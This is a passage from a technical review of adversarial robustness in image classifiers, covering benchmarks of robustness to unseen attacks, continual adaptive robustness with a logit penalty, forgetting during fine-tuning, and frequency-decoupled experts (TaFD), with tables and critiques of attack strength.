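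Architecture and data augmentation also matter somewhat. With TrivialAugment augmentation, a vision transformer is less accurate than a WideResNet-34-10 under the L∞ training attack (46.6% compared with 54.2%). It is more accurate under the unseen attacks (30.4% compared with 28.6%), but neither network is close to robust.

### Methods that beat the trend

Li and colleagues use the fitted line to look for methods that transfer unusually well. They calculate effective robustness as

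$$R'(f)=R_{\text{unseen}}(f)-\beta\big(R_{\text{seen}}(f)\big)$$

where R_seen and R_unseen are network f's accuracy under the training attack and its average accuracy under the unseen attacks, and β is the line's prediction. In the table, all accuracies are in per cent, and each of the first four methods follows an ordinary adversarially trained network that Li and colleagues chose for comparison. The effective robustness of the two PAT networks is calculated here from the fitted lines.

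| Network | Clean | L∞, 8/255 | Unseen average | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.3 | 53.5 | 27.9 | −1.9 |
| Hypersphere embedding | 85.1 | 53.8 | 46.2 | 16.2 |
| Adversarial training | 91.1 | 66.0 | 34.0 | −1.7 |
| Adaptive smoothing | 95.2 | 69.5 | 46.7 | 9.4 |
| Adversarial training | 80.4 | 39.0 | 21.8 | −1.3 |
| MMA | 84.4 | 41.9 | 35.1 | 10.7 |
| Adversarial training | 86.5 | 52.4 | 26.5 | −2.8 |
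| Variation regularisation | 72.7 | 49.9 | 34.7 | 6.6 |
| PAT-AlexNet | 71.6 | 28.6 | 43.3 | about 25 |
| PAT with variation regularisation | 72.5 | 29.4 | 47.8 | about 29 |

Regularised PAT has the best average, at 47.8%, but two of the six attacks, LPA and PPGD, are not really unseen for it. PAT trains on a faster version of LPA, and PPGD searches within the same kind of perceptual bound. Li and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to compare different kinds of defence fairly. The network also did well under StAdv and recolouring in Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal's tests, so the gain is not limited to LPA and PPGD.

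Hypersphere embedding has much higher clean accuracy than PAT-AlexNet (85.1% compared with 71.6%) and is not trained on a perceptual attack. An ordinary network scores each class by multiplying a vector of features by a vector of weights. Hypersphere embedding scales both vectors to length 1, so the score depends only on the angle between them. The hypersphere network ranks 70th by accuracy under the L∞ training attack but third in OODRobustBench's overall ranking, which combines unseen attacks with norm attacks on changed images.

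Adaptive smoothing, which mixes the output probabilities of a robust network and an accurate ordinary one, ranks first overall. MMA gives each training image its own perturbation budget.

### Were the attacks strong enough?

For their norm attack, Li and colleagues used a fast method called MM5 and checked it against AutoAttack. The results differed by an average of only 0.16 points. MM5 was too weak for two networks, including MMA, so they tested MMA with a stronger version. They report no similar check for StAdv, ReColorAdv or the perceptual attacks, the attacks on which the methods above the trend would have to gain most.

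The hypersphere result shows why such a check matters. If the network's accuracy under the two norm attacks and recolouring matches the fitted lines, it must average about 38% under PPGD, LPA and StAdv to reach its 46.2% average over all six attacks. The lines predict 5% for those three. PAT-AlexNet, which was trained on perceptual attacks, averaged 33.6% under them in Laidlaw and colleagues' tests. It would be surprising if changing the last layer of an L∞-trained network worked better than perceptual training.

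The scale of the network's scores may be another explanation. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so unless the network multiplies its cosines by a constant, the correct label's score can exceed any other by at most 2. StAdv and ReColorAdv balance that lead against a smoothness penalty, and LPA against a distance penalty. When the scores are small, the penalties count for more, and the attack may mostly reduce them rather than the lead. AutoAttack includes a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, which would explain why the network gains nothing unusual under L∞. Multiplying the scores by a positive constant before the attack would test this conjecture without changing any label.

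Adaptive smoothing may also score well simply because its mixture of networks is harder for gradient attacks to search. Four adversarially trained WideResNet-70-16 networks in the benchmark that don't use it each average between 33.6% and 35.8% accuracy under the unseen attacks. Mixing a network of this design with a normally trained ResNet-152 gives 46.7%, although normally trained networks have almost no accuracy under such attacks. Under the well-checked L∞ attack, the mixture is slightly less accurate than the best of the four, at 69.5% against 70.7%.

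The PAT-AlexNet score is uncertain. Laidlaw and colleagues' results average 42.1% over PPGD, LPA, StAdv and ReColorAdv, but Li and colleagues report 48.4% at the same stated budgets. The two sets of results agree to within 2 points for PAT-self and the three networks trained on several attacks.

MultiRobustBench ran StAdv and ReColorAdv for 20 iterations, compared with 100 in OODRobustBench. Laidlaw and Feizi's combined attack was much stronger with 300 iterations than with 100, so 20 may be far too few. Dai and colleagues also trained and tested their specialists with the 20-step attacks. A weak attack could therefore raise or lower CR, because it inflates the accuracy of both the specialists and the network under test.

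Both benchmarks follow RobustBench's rules on which networks to exclude, which removes the most obvious cases of hidden gradients. That is probably enough to trust the broad trends, since most of the networks use standard adversarial training. It isn't enough to establish that hypersphere embedding or adaptive smoothing resists StAdv and recolouring. A tester could check this by making warped and recoloured images that fool an ordinary adversarially trained network of the same design, then trying them on the network that uses either method. If many of those images also fooled it, its high score would have come from the attack's failure to find images that do.

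## Updating a classifier as new attacks appear, 2024–2026

The best worst-case score on MultiRobustBench was 3.30 out of 100, so no classifier tested there came close to resisting every attack. In response, Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024) proposed a different goal in *Position*, because they think one fixed model is unlikely to resist all current and future attacks. Under this goal, which they call adversarial resilience, a classifier should resist a new attack somewhat, and its owner should be able to update it quickly after learning of the attack.

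A company that filters harmful images from a social network, for example, might tolerate a new attack getting past its filter one day, as long as the attack soon stops working. Under the usual definition of robustness, the filter has failed no matter how quickly the company recovers.

Full resilience is very hard to achieve because the defender sees only the images that users send in, without the labels and clean originals that adversarial training normally needs. There may be few examples of the new attack, and an attacker who knows that the model learns from incoming images can send some that corrupt it. Dai and colleagues therefore define an easier problem, continual adaptive robustness (CAR), in which the defender finds out how the new attack works and can then run it on the labelled training images.

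### Two tolerances and a grace period

In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025), Dai and colleagues give a compact definition of CAR. Let T(P) be the time at which the defender discovers attack P, and K(t) the set of attacks discovered by time t. The loss of a model h at time t is its loss under whichever known attack does most damage to each image:

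$$\mathcal L(h,t)=\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{P\in K(t)}\ell\big(h(P(x,y,h)),y\big)\Big]$$

A defence achieves CAR if its model h_t satisfies, at every time t after deployment,

$$\mathcal L(h_t,t)\le\begin{cases}\delta_{\text{unknown}} & \text{if } t-T(P)<\Delta t \text{ for some known attack } P\\ \delta_{\text{known}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The first tolerance, δ_unknown, is the larger one, and Δt is the grace period. Suppose the tolerances are error rates of 70% and 50% and the grace period is a day. The known attacks may then together fool the model on up to 70% of images for a day after the defender learns of a new attack, and on up to 50% after that.

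Retraining from scratch each time a new attack is discovered would require a long grace period, while training one model to resist unseen attacks and never updating it would require a large δ_known.

### Continual robust training and the logit penalty

Continual robust training is a compromise between these two options. The defender first trains on a known attack, then fine-tunes the network briefly each time a new one appears. Dai and colleagues compare fine-tuning on the newest attack only, on the most damaging known attack for each image, and on a mixture. The mixture extends Croce and Hein's E-AT to arbitrary attacks, again using one attack per batch.

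They also add a penalty on how far an attack can move the logits, the network's ten output scores before it converts them to probabilities:

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\Big[\ell\big(h(P_C(x_i,y_i,h)),y_i\big)+\lambda\max_{x'\in C(x_i)}\|h(x')-h(x_i)\|_2\Big]$$

C(x_i) contains every image that the chosen attack can make from x_i. To compute the penalty for a warping or JPEG attack, the trainer runs that attack but maximises the logit distance instead of the classification loss. One step of this search is enough in most of the experiments.

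The penalty resembles the one in TRADES, which compares output probabilities instead of logits. It is also close to variation regularisation, whose penalty is always between one and two times as large.

A theorem motivates the penalty. Let A and B be two attacks, with A causing the larger average loss. For n randomly drawn images, with probability at least 1 − ρ,

$$\mathcal L_A(h)-\mathcal L_B(h)\le \frac{M_1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(\max_{x'\in C_A(x_i)}\|h(x')-h(x_i)\|_2+\max_{x'\in C_B(x_i)}\|h(x')-h(x_i)\|_2\Big)+D$$

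M₁ limits how fast the loss can change with the logits, and is √2 for cross-entropy. D accounts for the sample having only n images. If A can move the logits by 2 on average and B by 0.5, the losses differ by at most about 3.5 + D.

As in the proof of the 2022 bound, the gap in loss is at most M₁ times the distance between the logits of the two worst images, one for each attack. By the triangle inequality, that distance is at most the sum of the distances from each image's logits to those of the original image.

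Unlike the 2022 bound, this one doesn't require either attack to include the other, but it assumes that the loss changes at a limited rate and never exceeds some value M₂. Classification error breaks the first assumption because it jumps from 0 to 1 when the predicted label changes, so the theorem limits the gap in loss but not directly the gap in accuracy. The n images must also be independent of training. Dai and colleagues give D as M₂√(ln(2/ρ)/2n), but the difference between two losses can range from −M₂ to M₂, so D should be twice as large, which matters little when n is large.

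A more important limitation is that both losses in the theorem come from the same network. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not compare a network before and after fine-tuning, which is when forgetting happens. During initial training, the penalty also reduces only the term for the known attack. It helps against later attacks only if a network with stable logits under one attack tends to have stable logits under others, and only experiments can show whether this is true.

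### Accuracy on unseen attacks after initial training

Dai and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-28-10 networks. Their attacks were L2 at 0.5, L∞ at 8/255, StAdv at 0.05, ReColorAdv at 0.06 and the eight attacks from Kaufmann and colleagues' benchmark at medium strength. The table shows the percentage accuracy of networks each trained on one attack, with and without the penalty at λ = 0.5.

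| Test attack | L2-trained | With penalty | L∞-trained | With penalty | JPEG-trained | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1 | 89.6 | 85.5 | 83.2 | 90.3 | 87.3 |
| L2 | 70.0 | 70.3 | 59.4 | 58.2 | 56.5 | 60.4 |
| L∞ | 29.4 | 34.2 | 51.0 | 51.5 | 21.5 | 29.1 |
| StAdv | 0.8 | 17.4 | 6.3 | 19.5 | 0.5 | 11.7 |
| ReColorAdv | 33.7 | 51.0 | 56.3 | 61.0 | 34.7 | 46.7 |
| JPEG | 64.2 | 66.8 | 54.0 | 53.9 | 73.5 | 74.4 |
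| Elastic | 45.1 | 48.8 | 51.0 | 49.8 | 40.0 | 43.5 |
| Gabor | 66.9 | 65.6 | 68.9 | 68.8 | 68.6 | 72.7 |
| Snow | 24.6 | 28.7 | 36.8 | 37.9 | 21.1 | 24.3 |
| Pixel | 15.0 | 22.5 | 20.6 | 22.8 | 10.6 | 17.8 |
| Wood | 70.9 | 73.2 | 64.2 | 63.5 | 74.3 | 75.4 |
| Glitch | 80.3 | 79.7 | 75.9 | 73.6 | 78.4 | 77.1 |
| Kaleidoscope | 30.1 | 28.8 | 39.4 | 39.9 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Union of all 12 | 0.1 | 5.9 | 1.3 | 5.5 | 0.1 | 3.4 |

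The penalty helps mainly against StAdv and recolouring. For the L∞-trained network, the whole gain in average accuracy comes from these two attacks, and the changes under the other ten add up to a small loss. Union accuracy stays below 6% for all six networks, so an attacker who can choose the attack for each image still causes errors on more than 94% of images.

A penalty that takes less computation compares the clean image with a randomly perturbed copy, without searching for the worst one. In the L∞-trained network, it raised accuracy under StAdv to 42.3% and union accuracy to 8.4%, but lowered accuracy under L∞ attacks by about 10 points. Dai and colleagues advise against using it in fine-tuning because it often reduced union accuracy in their fine-tuning tests on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

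### JPEG training transfers better than it receives

Under the JPEG attack, the L2-trained network is only 9 points less accurate than the JPEG-trained one. This fits the earlier explanation that JPEG's cosine transform preserves the L2 norm. L∞ training also helps, leaving 54.0% accuracy. Croce and Hein measured 5.1% for an L∞-trained network of the same architecture, so their JPEG budget was probably much larger.

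Training on most of the other attacks gives little protection against JPEG. The table shows accuracy under the JPEG attack, in per cent, for networks trained on each of them.

| Training attack | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| ReColorAdv | 45.4 | 50.1 |
| Elastic | 11.2 | 20.5 |
| StAdv | 11.1 | 11.3 |
| Glitch | 3.1 | 21.7 |
| Gabor | 2.1 | 26.4 |
| Pixel | 1.8 | 4.9 |
| Snow | 0.9 | 6.1 |
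| Wood | 0.4 | 6.2 |
| Kaleidoscope | 0.0 | 16.7 |

Robustness often transfers from one attack to another but not in reverse. The JPEG-trained network is 74.3% accurate under Wood, but the Wood-trained network is only 0.4% accurate under JPEG. Glitch and Gabor show the same pattern. The first attack a defender trains on therefore matters a lot. L2, L∞ and JPEG all look like much better choices than Wood or Snow, though Dai and colleagues leave the best choice open.

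### How fine-tuning forgets

To simulate attacks appearing over time, Dai and colleagues trained a network on L2, then fine-tuned it on StAdv, L∞ and ReColorAdv in turn, for ten epochs each. The table shows the results of fine-tuning on only the newest attack, with no penalty. The last column gives union accuracy over the attacks introduced so far, and all figures are in per cent.

| Latest training attack | L2 | StAdv | L∞ | ReColorAdv | Union so far |
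|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 69.7 | 2.1 | 28.4 | 44.9 | 69.7 |
| StAdv | 45.5 | 54.5 | 6.1 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| L∞ | 70.5 | 11.2 | 41.6 | 63.5 | 8.0 |
| ReColorAdv | 66.5 | 3.9 | 29.6 | 69.0 | 2.5 |

Fine-tuning on StAdv lowers the network's accuracy under L2 attacks by 24 points, and fine-tuning on L∞ then removes most of its resistance to StAdv. After training on all four attacks, the network is barely more robust to their union than it was at the start. With the penalty in both stages, the StAdv update lowers accuracy under L2 by less than 8 points.

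Fine-tuning can also reduce robustness to attacks that the defender hasn't discovered yet. The penalised L2-trained network has 34.0% accuracy under L∞ attacks, which it wasn't trained on. After mixed fine-tuning on L2 and StAdv, its accuracy under L∞ falls to 15.4%.

*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* reports a similar problem in an L∞-trained CIFAR-10 network fine-tuned for three epochs on one attack after another. The changes in accuracy, summed over all pairs of attacks, were a net loss. Training on norm-bounded attacks improved robustness to most of the other attacks, but training on those other attacks usually reduced robustness to the norm-bounded ones.

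The same paper explains forgetting by how far fine-tuning moves the network's weights. If R is the average loss over an old and a new attack, a weight change Δθ is safe, to a good approximation, when

$$\|\Delta\theta\|<\frac{2\,\|\nabla R\|\cos\psi}{\lambda_{\max}}$$

Here ψ is the angle between the gradient of R and the gradient of the new attack's loss, and λ_max measures how sharply R curves. If the gradient has length 1 and the curvature is 10, the weights can move by 0.1 when the angle is 60 degrees but only by 0.035 when it is 80 degrees. A larger angle means the two attacks conflict more, so fine-tuning on the new one does harm sooner. The paper's remedy is to switch attacks often, favouring those where training has recently reduced the loss on both that attack and others.

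### What the penalty gains in the full sequence

The next table compares networks that have trained on all four attacks. Accuracy is in per cent, and the last column gives the hours needed for the final update, or for all of training if the network was trained from scratch.

| Method | Clean | L2 | StAdv | L∞ | ReColorAdv | Union | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest attack only | 90.4 | 66.5 | 3.9 | 29.6 | 69.0 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
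| Newest only, penalty | 90.5 | 61.6 | 25.8 | 27.4 | 69.3 | 19.2 | 4.2 |
| Mixture | 86.6 | 68.8 | 44.8 | 36.0 | 68.1 | 29.4 | 2.3 |
| Mixture, penalty | 87.6 | 68.1 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 72.4 | 34.9 | 3.4 |
| Most damaging attack | 83.6 | 66.2 | 57.5 | 37.8 | 69.3 | 36.0 | 8.5 |
| From scratch, maximum | 84.3 | 57.6 | 52.3 | 41.7 | 65.1 | 37.4 | 61.1 |

With mixed fine-tuning, the penalty raises union accuracy across L2, L∞, StAdv and recolouring attacks by 5.48 points, though the paper's introduction omits L∞ when describing this gain. Nearly all of the improvement comes from StAdv.

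Fine-tuning on the most damaging attack without a penalty reaches slightly higher union accuracy than the penalised method. Both take about 27 hours over the whole sequence, because the penalty roughly doubles initial training time but makes later updates much faster. This helps a defender with a short grace period, since the extra training happens before deployment. The penalised method is also 4 points more accurate on clean images.

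The order of the attacks also matters. In a sequence that starts with L∞ and ends with L2, the penalty raises the mixture's final union accuracy by only 1 point, from 37.2% to 38.2%. Fine-tuning on the most damaging attack reaches 41.5%, better than training from scratch. On CIFAR-100, the penalty generally gives no improvement.

The StAdv results may also be too high. Two of the paper's tables list an L∞-trained network with the penalty, with the same clean accuracy (83.18%) and almost identical accuracy under norm-bounded attacks. Accuracy under StAdv, however, is 34.8% in the table for the sequence and 19.5% in the table for the 12-attack test. If both tables describe the same network, the sequence experiments used a much weaker StAdv attack.

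Even on the published figures, the penalised mixture would meet the example tolerances (70% error when an attack appears and 50% after fine-tuning) for StAdv but not for L∞. The error for L∞ is about 85% when the attack appears and 64% after fine-tuning.

### Separating attack families by frequency

A defender who already knows several very different attacks can also give each kind its own part of the network. Xie, He and Fang (2026) do this in *TaFD* with threat-aware frequency decoupling. They argue that training one set of weights against both norm-bounded noise and colour changes creates a conflict.

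The argument concerns the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For the network to distinguish classes, the loss must change fast enough along some direction u, and the shortest gradient that achieves this points along u. If the network also ignores colour changes, the gradient must be perpendicular to every colour direction. Suppose the part of u that lies along colour directions has 60% of u's length. The perpendicular part then has 80%, so the gradient must be 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as long, and a small L2 attack raises the loss 25% faster. This shows that ignoring colour completely can make a network more vulnerable to very small L2 attacks, but not how much robustness to colour changes conflicts with L2 robustness at ordinary attack sizes.

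TaFD first measures how each attack distributes energy across low, middle and high frequencies, in both brightness and colour. It uses these measurements to sort the attacks into six groups, then trains a small classifier to recognise an image's group. Layers in the main network filter the frequencies differently for each group and send the result to a separate set of weights, called an expert.

Xie and colleagues train and test on L∞ attacks at 8/255, L2 attacks at 0.5 and five colour attacks. The colour attacks are ReColorAdv, ACE (which applies a colour filter), ALA (which changes lightness), HSVAdv (which shifts hue and saturation) and RetouchUAA (which imitates photo retouching). The table gives percentages for TaFD and the best other method on each of two architectures.

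| Test attack | ResNet-34, average training | ResNet-34, TaFD | MobileViT-XS, Meta Noise Generation | MobileViT-XS, TaFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7 | 93.7 | 83.2 | 92.7 |
| L∞ | 26.0 | 34.4 | 40.1 | 40.8 |
| L2 | 47.5 | 51.0 | 67.1 | 63.4 |
| ACE | 61.6 | 69.6 | 40.0 | 52.6 |
| ALA | 74.7 | 80.2 | 49.8 | 69.8 |
| HSVAdv | 59.2 | 68.7 | 32.3 | 47.5 |
| ReColorAdv | 49.7 | 47.2 | 30.8 | 47.0 |
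| RetouchUAA | 64.1 | 70.3 | 33.6 | 51.9 |
| Average of the seven attacks | 54.7 | 60.2 | 42.0 | 53.3 |

The headline gain of 11.3 points is only for MobileViT-XS, a small network that combines convolutions with a transformer. On ResNet-34 the gain is 5.5 points, and TaFD is slightly worse than average training against ReColorAdv. In a second test, Xie and colleagues replaced every colour attack except ACE with StAdv and GPGD, which searches among images that a generative model can produce. TaFD averaged 53.6% on ResNet-34, compared with 47.9% for average training.

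These averages hide low accuracy against some attacks. Union accuracy on ResNet-34 cannot exceed 34.4% in the first test, well below what ordinary L∞ training achieves against L∞ alone. Some of the competing methods also seem badly trained. RAMP has 3.3% accuracy under L∞ on ResNet-34 but 35.8% on MobileViT-XS, and the RAMP paper reported about 46% for a ResNet-18 trained on norm-bounded attacks.

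The switch between experts may also hinder gradient attacks, because a hard choice has no useful gradient. Xie and colleagues replace it with a smooth approximation when they run their attacks. On CIFAR-100, they also tried to make the group classifier choose the wrong expert. The group classifier's accuracy fell almost to zero under L∞ and ReColorAdv, but the main network did not make more errors. They take this as evidence that misleading the group classifier weakens the attack, but it could also mean that pursuing two goals at once made the search less effective. A stronger test would be to attack each expert separately, then keep the images that the group classifier sends to that expert.

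TaFD trains on every attack in these tests, so the results do not measure its robustness to unseen attacks. The tests also do not include a JPEG attack. A defender could perhaps assign a newly discovered attack to an existing group and update only that group's expert, but Xie and colleagues did not try this.

### Attacks that nobody has noticed

Continual training helps only after the defender has noticed an attack and worked out how to reproduce it. Until then, the defender depends entirely on the model's robustness to unseen attacks. The 2025 definition of CAR leaves undiscovered attacks out of K(t), so a model could satisfy it even if a secret attack fooled the model on every image. The 2024 definition is stricter because it requires the loss to stay within δ_unknown for as long as the attacker knows an attack that the defender doesn't.

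In their 2024 paper, Dai and colleagues accept that a real system would need monitoring to detect new attacks and recreate them for training. They suggest combining a detector with people who label a few suspicious images, but the detector must also resist attack.

Fast updating helps less the longer an attack stays hidden. If someone uses an attack in secret for 30 days, a 3.4-hour fine-tuning run would end the exposure after 30.1 days, and a 61-hour retraining run would end it after 32.5 days. Fine-tuning would therefore shorten the exposure by only 7%. If researchers publish the attack before anyone uses it, the exposure would last 3.4 hours with fine-tuning instead of 61 hours with retraining, a reduction of 94%. Continual training therefore helps much more against published attacks than against secret ones.

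Even after the defender has discovered and trained on all four attacks in the main sequence, those attacks can still fool the penalised network on about 65% of test images. *Auto-ART*, a 2026 review of the field, ranks worst-case robustness to multiple attacks first among five research gaps and continual robustness fifth.
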